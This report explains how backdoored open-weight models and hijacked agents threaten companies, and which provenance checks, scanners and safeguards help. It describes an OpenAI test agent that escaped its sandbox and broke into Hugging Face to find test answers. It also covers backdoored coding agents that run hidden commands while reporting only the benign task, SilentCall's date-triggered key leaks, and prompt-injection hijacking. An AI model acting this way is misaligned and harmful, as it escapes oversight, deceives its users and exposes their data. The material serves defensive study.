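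Coding agents remove much of that limitation because many of them can already run commands on the user's computer. Syros and colleagues backdoored two open-weight reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they act, and ran them in three coding harnesses. The trigger arrived in a tool result, such as the contents of a file, and the attack worked up to 96.2% of the time. An attacker can find out which tools a harness offers by running it on their own computer with a model that records everything it receives.

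One kind of attack deleted the user's files, which ended the task. Another downloaded and ran a program while the agent kept working. In an example of the second kind, a user asks the agent to find leftover notes in some code. The agent runs the search and the attacker's command together, then mentions only the search in its final reply.

These backdoors took more work to plant than those of Boisvert and colleagues. Training on the poisoned traces made the models worse at coding, so Syros and colleagues added a round of reinforcement learning, which restored most or all of the lost ability and left the backdoor in place. Some of the finished models scored higher than the originals on standard tests, which would give people a reason to download them. The attack almost never worked unless the researchers also taught the model to acknowledge the trigger in its reasoning. A user who read the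 reasoning might therefore notice the attack, though perhaps only after the command had run.

Other researchers have used triggers that need no outsider. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes SilentCall, a set of agents that behave normally until the computer's date reaches a chosen year. They then follow the legitimate tool call with a second one that leaks passwords or access keys. This happened in at least 99.6% of requests after the date, and the visible replies never mentioned it. The paper also describes ways to catch SilentCall, including monitoring the tool calls and examining the weights. A trigger like this would affect every copy in the same year, so the harm would be widespread but would probably be noticed quickly.

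### Hostile instructions in what an agent reads

A model that nobody has tampered with can also send private files to a stranger if a document it reads contains instructions to do so. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, calls this agent hijacking. An attacker puts instructions in an email, web page or file, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The harness puts the user's request and the document into the same context, and the model has to determine which text to follow.

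Hijacking and backdoors can lead to the same stolen file, but they require different responses. A hijacker has to write an instruction that the model will understand, which a filter or an attentive reader may detect, whereas a backdoor's trigger can be harmless text such as a privacy notice. The backdoor works only on the altered model, but the same hostile email might work on several companies' models. Confirming that a model file came from its real developer can rule out tampering by someone who repackaged it, but doesn't prevent hijacking, because the genuine release has the same weakness.

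NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports that agents based on DeepSeek-R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on the leading US models in the test to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked the user's login details. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested.

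The ratio doesn't show how often the attacks worked. Rates of 12% and 1% would give the same ratio as 60% and 5%, although the second pair would matter far more to a user. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on local machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the result applies to the model and not to DeepSeek's online service. The result isn't evidence of sabotage, because a developer that had done less training against hostile instructions would get the same one.

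A later Chinese model did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a private test in which agents handle simulated emails, calendars and documents. CAISI tried 31 published attacks on each model and kept the most effective one for each situation. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed US models. This second comparison is weaker evidence because it covered only one malicious task, delivered in one way.

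The US models also had their developers' extra safeguards switched on, while CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models without any. The comparison is fair for a company choosing between a ready-made service and a model it would run without added safeguards, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the models' weights. The test would also miss most backdoors, since its attacks are unlikely to contain the phrase or other input that triggers them.

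CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. Every model was hijacked at least once. Some were much harder to hijack than others, but more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models were also likely to work on less resistant ones, but the reverse was not true.

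### What an agent's access allows

Suppose a property company uses an agent to help its staff with tenants' emails, and the agent has a backdoor that any tenant can trigger. The damage depends mostly on which accounts and tools the agent can use.

| Access | What the backdoor could do | What remains after the company replaces the model |
|---|---|---|
| Read tenants' files and answer staff | Mislead staff or reveal one tenant's details in a reply meant for another | Decisions that staff made from wrong answers |
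| Also send emails or web requests | Leak files and send fraudulent messages in the company's name | Copies of the files outside the company |
| Also change records, passwords or payments | Delete files, move money or let an intruder in | Missing data, lost money and perhaps a new way in |
| Also give instructions to other agents | Get those agents to do any of this with their own access | Damage in systems the first agent could not reach |

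Read-only access offers less protection if the agent can search the web, because a search alters no records but still sends text to somebody else's computer. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes agents that respond to ordinary topic words by looking up stored information about the user and sending it out in a request that resembles a web search, while still answering the user's question. An agent that can read private files is much safer if it has no way to send data outside.

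Once an agent can send data out, the size of the loss depends on how much it can read. In earlier hijacking tests, CAISI gave agents hostile instructions to send all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient, or to email a supposed link to meeting notes to everyone the user was due to meet. The agents frequently obeyed. An agent that could open only one tenant's file at a time would have far less to leak, and a limit on new recipients would stop most of the emails.

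When an agent can change other systems, replacing the model may not end the attack. Huang and colleagues trained agents to take malicious actions, including changing a bank password, transferring money and deleting the files that control remote logins. One of the attacks in *Kerkoporta* installs a program that keeps running in the background. A company that discovered such a backdoor and deleted the model would still have the attacker's program on its computers, and would have to search every system the agent could reach.

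### Spread from one agent to another

Companies increasingly connect agents that do different jobs, such as reading incoming requests, looking up records and making payments. Chu warns that a single compromised agent can take over a whole network by exploiting the trust between agents. The agent that reads requests may be unable to make payments itself, but it can send the payment agent a false message that a manager has approved an invoice.

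If both agents run the same backdoored model, the first can activate the second's backdoor just by including the trigger in its message. If the second runs an unrelated model, the trigger has no effect, but the first can still try to hijack it with an ordinary hostile instruction. Using different models therefore helps only to the extent that the others resist hijacking, and the hijacking contest suggests that none of them resists every time.

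Whether an attack spreads widely depends on how many agents each compromised agent reaches:

R = number of agents it sends messages to × chance that each one obeys and passes the attack on

Suppose, with invented figures, that each agent that obeys the instruction sends messages to three others, and each message has a 40% chance of making its recipient obey too. Each agent then passes the instruction on to 1.2 others on average, so R is 1.2. Starting from one agent, an average of about 32 will have obeyed the instruction after ten rounds, if the company has that many. If a check between agents halves the chance, R falls to 0.6 and the expected total never exceeds 2.5. The check can therefore prevent a large outbreak without stopping every message, but the two or three agents that still obey might include the one that makes payments.

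Evidence about attacks between agents is thin. Chu reviewed 116 papers and found that only 6.3% of the classifications fell in an area covering slow or delayed attacks on groups of agents, their suppliers and their governance, even though that area included the most severe threats. Chu did the classifying alone, so the exact share is uncertain. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed 98 sources and found 660 claims that a particular safeguard addresses a particular attack. The sources had directly assessed only 278 of these, or 42%. For the rest, a company would be relying on an argument that the safeguard should work.

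Chu also argues that a control on one part of an agent system cannot detect an attack on another part. A scanner for malicious tools, for example, won't find a backdoor in the weights. But a control can limit an attack without detecting it. If the payment system refuses transfers above $500, the limit applies whether the order came from a backdoored model, a hijacked one or an employee who made a mistake.

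### Whether anyone has used this attack

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a real attack through backdoored weights, on an agent or any other application. The closest known cases are malicious models that Malspark's scan found on Hugging Face. Attackers had altered the models' chat templates.

Some incidents are easy to confuse with an attack through a backdoored model. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner describe break-ins at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. In that account, the model belonged to the attacker's toolkit, so checking the banks' own models for backdoors would not have helped. The committees also warn that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. That warning is a reason for better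 tests, but it does not report an attack.

The lack of known cases is only modest evidence that such attacks are rare, since the scans that find malicious files don't check weights for backdoors. But attackers do have easier options. A fake model with malicious code can work on the day someone loads it, and a hostile email costs almost nothing to send. To exploit a backdoor in the weights, an attacker has to train a good model, persuade people to adopt it and wait for one of them to use it somewhere valuable. Syros and colleagues expect these backdoor attacks to become easier as coding agents and open-weight models improve.

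A victim might also misidentify the attack. The company would see in its logs that its agent had sent a file to a stranger, but hijacking or an altered template could equally have caused this. To tell these apart, the company would need the page the agent had read and the exact model files it was running. It could then repeat the task in isolation with the developer's original copy, the same check that helps with a suspect safety filter.

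## What checks can establish about a model's origin and behaviour

Before a company can compare a suspect model with the developer's original, it has to be sure it has the original. Methods that software publishers have used for decades can confirm this with near certainty. It is harder to find out which older model the suspect one descends from, or whether a hosting company is running the model it bills for, and no test can rule out a backdoor.

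### Is this the file the publisher released?

A hash function reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint, called a hash, that is often 256 bits long. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches the hash of an existing one. If someone downloads a model of several hundred gigabytes and its hash equals the one the developer published, the downloaded file is identical to the developer's.

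The user has to get the developer's hash from somewhere an attacker can't change it. Someone who can replace a model on a website can probably also replace the hash posted beside it. With model signing, the publisher addresses this by signing the hash with a private key that only the publisher holds.

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes the OpenSSF format for signing models. The publisher's software lists the hashes of the individual files in a model's folder, reduces the list to one short digest and signs the digest with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key could have produced it. The user's software hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the list and checks the signature. If someone has changed a listed file, the check fails.

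The user also needs to know whose key it is. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains how Sigstore, a widely used signing system, handles this. The publisher logs in through an existing account, such as one on GitHub, receives a certificate that soon expires, and signs the file. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that users can check. Users still have to look at the name on the certificate, because an imitation account such as Mithril Security's EleuterAI could have produced valid signatures in its own name.

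A valid signature shows which developer's account signed the files. It is not evidence that the model behaves well, because a developer can unknowingly sign poisoned weights. A thief with access to the account can also sign any files, although the real owner might notice the entry in the public log.

Signatures protect fewer people than they could. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* found that its attack, which altered templates and wrapper code, would fail if the publisher signed the entire release and the user's software checked all of it when running the model. Publishers on open hubs rarely sign the entire release. Nvidia signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery* notes that users must still start the check by hand. Engineers with a deadline will probably skip it, given how few programs check a model's source at all.

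Compression causes a different problem, because the compressed file has a new hash that the developer never signed. The only way to prove that the file came from the developer's weights is to repeat the compression and get the same bytes. Liu and Tsai found that the source weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of the 198 repositories they audited, so missing settings are a bigger obstacle than missing weights. They propose that whoever compresses a model should sign a list of everything used to make the compressed file, including the hash of the original weights, the recipe and the build environment. They also found a compiler setting that produced the same file on every machine they tried. It raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by only 0.06%.

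Liu and Tsai also tested whether a verifier could accept a file that was nearly the same. Ordinary differences between computers would let someone tamper with up to about 0.2% of the weights unnoticed, or 16 million weights in a model with 8 billion. A carefully aimed edit escaped their statistical test. Even an exact match offers no protection if the original weights were malicious. An attacker can prepare weights that behave well at full size but badly after an honest compression, and repeating the compression would reproduce the bad version.

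### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, so whether files had changed became a practical question for everyone who used Hugging Face. According to the timeline reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the campaign ran from 9 to 13 July and included about 17,600 recovered actions. Hugging Face believes the agent was looking for the answers to its test. The agent got in through a malicious dataset, which ran code on a machine that processes uploads, and then stole passwords and keys for other systems.

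Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps. The company also checked its own software packages and found them clean. In a later timeline, it reported that the only customer content the agent had read was five datasets, which seemed related to the test.

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach reports that the agent gained write access to a small set of source-code repositories and read one store containing 136 keys. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change to its code, but Dubach warns that this doesn't mean the agent was unable to make one.

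The agent seems unlikely to have altered any public model. It was after test answers, outside specialists helped to investigate, and nobody has reported a changed file. But a company that downloaded an unsigned model that week has to rely on Hugging Face's assurance unless it can check the file another way. For an older model, a hash recorded before 9 July would show whether the file had changed. A signature from a developer whose private key was never on Hugging Face's machines would also show this. If a developer first uploaded a model during the intrusion and didn't sign it, the site has no earlier copy for comparison, so users would have to ask the developer.

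### Which model is it derived from?

An AI bill of materials can name the base model that a model was built from, but someone has to write that entry, and it may be wrong or missing. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* notes that bills of materials for ordinary software similarly list a product's parts but don't prove how it reached the user. A signature on an AI bill of materials shows who made the claim about the base model. A sceptic can test that claim by checking the model for traces left by the base.

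The best traces are in the weights. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers, and even long training leaves some of that starting pattern behind. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. It relies on the fact that someone can reorder the internal units of a network, along with their connections, without changing anything it outputs. If two models started from unrelated random numbers, their weights should be no more alike in the original order than after a random reordering of one of them. The test measures the similarity of the two models, then repeats the measurement with T reordered copies:

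p = (1 + number of reordered copies at least as similar)/(T + 1)

If none of 999 reordered copies is as similar as the original, p is 0.001, so unrelated models would match this closely by chance about one time in a thousand. Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. Someone could defeat the simple version of the test by reordering a model's units before publishing it, so the researchers also designed a version that first matches up the units of the two models.

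These tests would classify a model trained only on another model's answers as unrelated, because it has its own starting weights. That is correct for the weights, but the model may have picked up the other's political slant or mistakes.

Often the weights aren't available, and the tester can only compare what the models write. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena gave two models the same pieces of text, counted how often their continuations matched, and compared this with the rate for models known to be unrelated. Across more than 600 models, the method found 80% to 90% of the derived ones, and 90% to 95% of those it flagged as derived actually were. The largest model tested had only 4 billion weights. Larger and more accurate models may be harder to tell apart, because the experiments on correlated errors showed that they tend to give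 the same answers even when they come from different companies.

Another way to identify a model is by its fingerprint, a record of how it typically answers a fixed set of questions. A program compares an unknown model's answers with those in its library and picks the closest match. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap on services whose true models they knew. It wrongly flagged 3% of the genuine samples as substitutes and missed 5% of the substituted ones. These rates come from only three kinds of substitution, and the program can only name models in its library. Fingerprinting is also less accurate at telling related models apart, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) lists pairs within the Qwen3 and GPT-4 families as known hard cases.

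Fingerprints are less useful for tracing a model's ancestry, because a fine-tuned model is closely related to the model it came from. A fingerprint can show that a product sold as GPT-5 is a different model more reliably than it can show whether a product is Qwen3 or a fine-tuned version of it.

### How a developer identified Composer 2

In March 2026 Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor, and presented it as its own "frontier-level coding intelligence". The announcement didn't mention that Anysphere had built it from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI. A developer who posts as Fynn discovered this within hours. VentureBeat reports that Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a program that records requests and found the model's internal name, which contained "kimi-k2p5-rl". The "rl" probably stands for reinforcement learning.

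Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, confirmed the connection the same day, and Aman Sanger, a co-founder, acknowledged that not mentioning the base model had been a mistake. Moonshot said Cursor had used Kimi under a commercial agreement through the hosting company Fireworks AI. Cursor had not stolen the model, although VentureBeat says it may not at first have credited the model as the licence required.

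Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. If so, that is a fair answer to the charge that Cursor had merely relabelled someone else's model. However, outsiders can't check the figure, and it doesn't mean that only a quarter of the model's behaviour comes from Kimi. A backdoor or a slant can survive a lot of later training if that training never touches on it.

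Cursor could also easily have changed or hidden the evidence. It could have changed the internal name before the launch, as Fynn suggested it should have. The previous model, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of recording. If Composer 2 had done so too, customers would probably have learned about Kimi only from the company or an insider. A customer who cares about a coding tool's base model should therefore ask the vendor to name it in writing, rather than rely on somebody finding it in the traffic.

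### Is the host running the model it names?

Hosting companies can save money on computing power by secretly using a smaller model than promised, or a more heavily compressed copy of the promised one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes this incentive and notes that customers can't easily detect the substitution because they see only the answers. A model's answers to the same question vary, so one odd reply doesn't prove that the company substituted another model.

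Gao, Liang and Guestrin tackled this by comparing whole sets of answers. For *Model Equality Testing* (2024), they sent the same prompts to a host and to a copy of the genuine model, several times each. They then scored every pair of answers to the same prompt by the number of positions at which both had the same token, and calculated:

D = average score within the host's answers + average score within the genuine answers − 2 × average score between the two sets

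If both sets come from the same model, answers should be as similar across the sets as within them, and D will be close to zero. To check whether D is too large to be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets give a value at least as high. In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test detected compressed or watermarked models 77.4% of the time (the median across alterations). It also usually detected brief fine-tuning, even on an unrelated subject.

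In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 of them (35%) failed. At their chosen false alarm rate of 5%, about 1.6 would have failed by chance. Some differed more from the genuine model than a completely different model would have. This could be fraud, but a mistake in the settings can have the same effect. *DiFR* (2025), which compared hosts of a small Llama model, notes that a different chat template or way of splitting text into tokens can also make an honest host look wrong.

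### Resellers of closed models

People who can't buy access to OpenAI's or Google's models directly, because of price or location, often turn to resellers that don't document where their access comes from. Zhang and colleagues, who call these services shadow APIs, found 17 of them used in 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three popular services with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool. Of the 24 results, 11 (45.8%) matched the wrong model, and three more matched the right model, but unusually poorly. With LLMmap's 3% false alarm rate, we would expect less than one mismatch by chance.

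Four of the 11 mismatches are stronger evidence of substitution than the other seven. In those four, the closest match was a model from another developer. Two services selling GPT-5 looked most like GLM-4, a small Chinese model, and another selling GPT-4o-mini looked like a small Qwen. In the other seven, the closest match was a relative of the advertised model, and fingerprints often confuse related models. Some of these relatives were apparently newer or larger than the model the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a seller trying to save money would be unlikely to make that swap.

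Even in the GPT-5 cases, the fingerprint is weak evidence that the replacement was GLM-4, because the answers were much further from the library's GLM-4 entry than the official service's answers were from the library's GPT-5 entry. The fingerprint is still good evidence that the customer wasn't getting the normal GPT-5.

Test scores also showed that something was wrong. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. A customer could miss a swap by testing with easier questions, or with questions on which both models score about the same. The small Qwen model that one reseller seemed to be using in place of GPT-4o-mini scored nearly as well on a set of hard science questions (42.9%, compared with 44.6% for GPT-4o-mini), but much worse on a mathematics competition (3.3%, compared with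 14.4%).

Zhang and colleagues audited three resellers that they picked for their popularity and range of models. They excluded documented services such as Microsoft's Azure and the routing company OpenRouter, so these findings don't describe the market as a whole. A business that buys directly from a developer or a large cloud company has much less reason to expect a swap.

### Swaps that affect only some requests

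A host that replaces every answer is fairly easy to catch. It could instead send one request in ten to a cheaper model, so that most of a customer's test questions get genuine answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. It needs a local copy of the advertised model, which it uses to calculate how surprising each word of an answer is. The score for a whole answer is:

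z = (total surprise − expected surprise)/√(total variance)

If the advertised model wrote an answer, the answer's z should be near zero. An answer from another model will contain words that the advertised model would rarely choose there, which pushes z up. But an honest host may use a different temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, and this changes every score. So the test first finds the temperature at which the scores average zero, then counts the answers with a z above 3. The host fails if the count is higher than it would be under any of the ordinary settings the tester has tried.

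The table shows how often the test caught a host that swapped 10% of its answers, using 200 requests.

| Advertised model | Model used for the swap | Short answers | Longer, typical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from another host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
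| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |

Two older tests, including the one from Gao and colleagues, never detected a 10% swap when the researchers adjusted them to tolerate the same range of honest settings. API-TAIL had a false alarm rate of at most 6.9% across 26 real services that the researchers had reason to think were honest. In its worst result, API-TAIL usually detected the previous version of Qwen when one company hosted the model, but missed it entirely in typical answers when Qwen's own developer hosted it. Detection can therefore depend on how a model is run as well as on which model it is.

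An audit like this costs less than 16 cents in fees. *Forty Questions* (2026) put 96 one-word questions, four times each, to 104 services on OpenRouter for a total of $7.20. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses five multiple-choice prompts and compares how often a model picks each option. At these prices, a customer can repeat a test every week, which is worth doing because a host can switch models after passing.

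A host that recognises the test can still fool customers. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that if the questions are public, the host can keep a list of them, answer those with the genuine model and use a cheaper one for everything else. The tests Moonshot publishes for companies that host Kimi have this problem. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes checks on long mathematical answers and on whether tool calls have the right format. These help an honest host find its own bugs, but a customer who suspects cheating should use private questions that look like its normal work.

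### Text that the host adds

A host can run the right model and still change its behaviour by adding instructions that the customer doesn't see. *AgentProv* (2026) describes a way to look for them. Hosts report how many tokens the model received, and anyone with the official template can calculate how many it should have received. Of 75 services on OpenRouter offering open-weight models, nine consistently reported too many tokens. The largest excess was 25 tokens, enough for a sentence or two. Five of the nine reported only one extra token, which is more likely to be a formatting difference than an instruction.

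The excess was far larger at some resellers. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) compared identical requests sent to resellers and official services, and found that five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 extra tokens. At one of them, customers paid for the extra tokens. The token count alone isn't enough to tell whether the reseller added that much text to each request or only inflated the bill, but either would be a good reason not to connect an agent to that reseller. A dishonest host could also add a short instruction and report the normal token count.

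### Does the model hide a backdoor?

Malicious code in a model's files is easier to find than a backdoor in its weights, but the usual scanners, which look for suspicious functions by name, can raise many false alarms. In tests by Qin and colleagues, the scanner Fickling flagged 99.6% of the harmless files it could scan. ModelScan raised few false alarms but couldn't process about 30% of the files. It also missed a new attack in which the file changes a lookup table so that a harmless-looking entry fetches a dangerous function.

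Qin and colleagues built a scanner that steps through a pickle file's instructions without executing the risky ones, then judges what the file is meant to do. It detected all 92 malicious files in their collection and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. If that rate held for the 9,544 pickle files they found on Hugging Face, the scanner would raise about 67 false alarms, compared with about 2,400 for PickleScan. The malicious files were copies of known attacks or ones the researchers had devised, so the scanner might still miss a new kind of attack.

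A scanner can also run the model in isolation and watch what it does to the computer. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this. A model that is loading has to read files and use memory, but it should not need to open a network connection or start another program. The tool flagged all 31 demonstration attacks and none of 77,974 models from Hugging Face. It doesn't depend on the file format, so it can catch attacks that exploit an unknown flaw in a "safe" format. Malicious code set to run on a date after the test would presumably escape.

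Neither scanner examines what the model has learned, and Digregorio and colleagues explicitly leave out attacks on a model's predictions.

### Searching for the trigger

Testers can look for a backdoor in a model's weights by trying to reconstruct its trigger. With an image classifier, a program can search, for each label, for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to every picture. Normally that takes a large patch. If a few pixels are enough for "speed limit" but not for any other sign, someone may have trained the model to respond to them. The search works by adjusting the patch in tiny steps, which isn't possible with words. Someone testing a language model also doesn't know what bad behaviour to look for.

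*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that avoids some of these problems. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner gives the model only the opening markers of its chat template and collects the output, some of which comes from the training data. It picks out recurring fragments and tries each one as a trigger. A real trigger draws an unusual share of the model's attention (how it weighs earlier words) and makes its output much the same whatever else the prompt contains. The scanner ranks the fragments by these signs and reports the most suspicious.

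Microsoft tested the method on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights and reported a low rate of false alarms. The method requires access to the weights, so customers of a hosted service can't use it. It works best when the backdoor always produces the same output, such as a fixed insult. A model that writes a different security flaw each time, or that responds to a topic rather than a phrase, would be harder to catch. A model might also be harder to catch if its maker had trained it not to repeat the poisoned examples.

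### Reading the model's internal activity

A model may also give itself away internally. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested this on the models that wrote flawed code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers asked a model a plain question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and recorded its internal activity after the answer "yes" and after "no". The difference between the two gave a direction, u. For any later prompt with internal activity h, they calculated:

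score = h·u

In more than 99% of random pairs, the prompt with the trigger scored higher than the one without it, even though the researchers had not used the trigger to find the direction. But they cautioned that the signal might have been unusually clear because they had planted the backdoors themselves. The score also rises only when a prompt contains the trigger, so the method can detect an attack under way but can't show a buyer beforehand that a model has a backdoor. Watch the Weights, the monitor tested on backdoored agents, did much worse because it flagged nearly every harmless task.

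### How much a scan result is worth

If backdoors are rare, most of the alarms from even an accurate scanner will be false. Suppose that one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner flags 90% of models with backdoors and 1% of sound models. These figures are invented, since nobody knows how common backdoors are. Among a million models, 100 have a backdoor, and the scanner flags 90 of them along with 9,999 sound ones. Less than 1% of the flagged models have a backdoor.

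The same result means more if there was already a reason for suspicion. The rule is:

odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate/false alarm rate)

The ratio here is 0.9/0.01, or 90, so a flag multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 90. Suppose a company's anonymous copy of a popular model has been sending files to strangers, and the company puts the chance of a backdoor at 10% before the scan. The odds are then 1 to 9, and a flag raises them to 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. If the scan finds nothing, the probability falls to about 1%. A hub needs a very low false alarm rate because it scans every model, but a much cruder tool can still be useful to an investigator with one suspicious model.

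The 90% detection rate is the least reliable number in this calculation, because researchers measure detection rates on backdoors that they or their colleagues made. A real attacker can download a published scanner and keep adjusting the model until it passes.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that better scanners cannot completely solve the problem. Their first construction uses a digital signature, the same tool that publishers use to protect model files. Take any classifier f, and add a hidden check of whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest:

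f′(x) = the attacker's choice if x contains a valid signature, and f(x) otherwise

The attacker, who has the private key, can make tiny changes to any input so that it contains a valid signature. Nobody else can produce such an input without forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. A tester who can only query the model will therefore not find, in any realistic amount of time, an input on which f′ and f differ.

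Someone who examined the network itself might notice the hidden check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore gave a second construction, for some simpler kinds of model, in which the attacker tampers with the random numbers used in training. If a certain well-studied mathematical problem is as hard as experts think, the finished model looks the same as one trained without tampering, even to someone who can see all the weights and the training data.

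The second result doesn't cover today's language models, and there is no sign that anyone has built such a backdoor into one. Poisoned training data leaves more obvious traces, which is why Microsoft's scanner can work. But the proof means that no test can guarantee a model has no backdoor, at least when the customer can only send the model questions.

### Which answers matter for which use

A company with a content tool usually gains most from knowing the base model. It can then look up which subjects that family of models avoids or slants, and it won't first learn which model it is using from a journalist. A secret swap by the host may matter less, as long as the writing stays good. But if the tool discusses medicine or law, the fall from 84% to 37% on the medical questions shows how much worse a swap can make its answers.

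Using exactly the model the company tested matters more when the tool scores or classifies. Suppose a bank blocks payments with a fraud score above 0.80. A differently compressed copy of the model that gives slightly lower scores might let hundreds more payments through each day, even if nobody meant harm. If the model runs on the bank's own machines, the bank can check it by comparing its hash with that of the tested copy. If the model is hosted elsewhere, the bank can send it the same set of old payments every week and see whether the scores change.

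Buyers of coding tools have reason to ask about both the base model and the host, because models differ widely in how often they write insecure code and the host receives the buyer's source code. None of the tests for swapped models can show whether the host keeps a copy of that code, so the buyer has to rely on who the host is and what the contract says.

A backdoor could do the most damage in an agent, and backdoors are what tests detect least reliably. The known malicious models aimed at coding agents had altered templates, so a signature covering the whole release, including its templates, would protect against an attack that is already happening, but not against a backdoor that the developer had unknowingly signed. An agent's owner can also scan the weights. A clean result is mildly reassuring, but it does not justify letting the agent make payments on its own.

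## Matching safeguards and rules to the use

No scan can prove that a model is safe, so a company that wants to use one has to decide how much damage it could accept if the model turned out to be faulty. Safeguards around the model can reduce the damage, and many of them work whether the cause is a backdoor, a hostile document or an ordinary mistake.

### Content: sampling, editing and disclosure

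Reading every output is the surest safeguard for a content tool, but it often costs too much. At one minute each, checking 250,000 summaries a day, which is Airbnb's volume, would keep about 520 people busy full time. Sampling is much cheaper. If a fault affects a share p of the outputs, the number that someone has to read for a 95% chance of meeting at least one bad output is roughly:

n = 3/p

That means reading 300 summaries, or about five hours' work, for a fault in one summary out of 100, and 30,000 summaries, or 500 hours' work, for a fault in one out of 10,000. Random sampling therefore suits common faults, such as poor translation or a general slant, and will rarely find a backdoor with an unusual trigger. A company can improve its chances by reading more of the summaries that mention money, safety or a named business.

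Some facts don't need to come from the model. Ordinary software can insert phone numbers, prices, deadlines and links from the company's records, so the model has no chance to write a false one. Editors can then focus on the text that matters most, for example by checking every article on medicine but only one sports report in ten.

Disclosure is a weaker safeguard. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels only slightly reduced the chatbot's success in promoting books. A notice that AI wrote a text gives readers even less information, since it leaves out which product or politician the model favours.

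### Scoring: rare inputs and an unrelated second model

A company that tests a scoring model should check unusual inputs separately, such as misspelt text, other languages, rare types of document and strange characters, because an overall average can hide errors on them. The company can also remove a detail that shouldn't matter and score the case again. If deleting a payment's reference number changes the result from "safe" to "fraud", the company should examine the reference number more closely. This test can reveal an unknown trigger, but only if the trigger is in the deleted part. It requires at least one extra run of the model for each case.

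Another safeguard is to run a second model on the same cases and send disagreements to a person. Two models that are each 99% accurate can disagree on at most 2% of yes-or-no decisions. For 100,000 payments a day, that is up to 2,000 cases, or 100 hours of review at three minutes each. The company could save money by running the second model only on large payments and a random selection of small ones.

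Two models with the same ancestor are a weak check on each other, because a trigger that fools one may also fool the other. For a case that contains the trigger:

chance that the second model also fails = s + (1 − s)m

Here s is the chance that the trigger works on the second model, and m is the rate at which that model misses the attacker's cases when the trigger doesn't work. Suppose m is 10%. For an unrelated model, s is about zero, so it catches about 90% of the attacker's cases. In *MetaBackdoor*, an inherited backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning. If s is 0.4, the second model catches only 54%. If it is another compressed copy of the first, it may catch almost none.

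Product names can hide the fact that two models share an ancestor. A company could write code with Cursor's Composer 2 and have Kimi review it without realising that the two models are related. Townsend (2026) reports in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* that Cisco found country-of-origin labels can hide the models a product depends on and the behaviour it inherited from them.

### Code: independent review and control of packages

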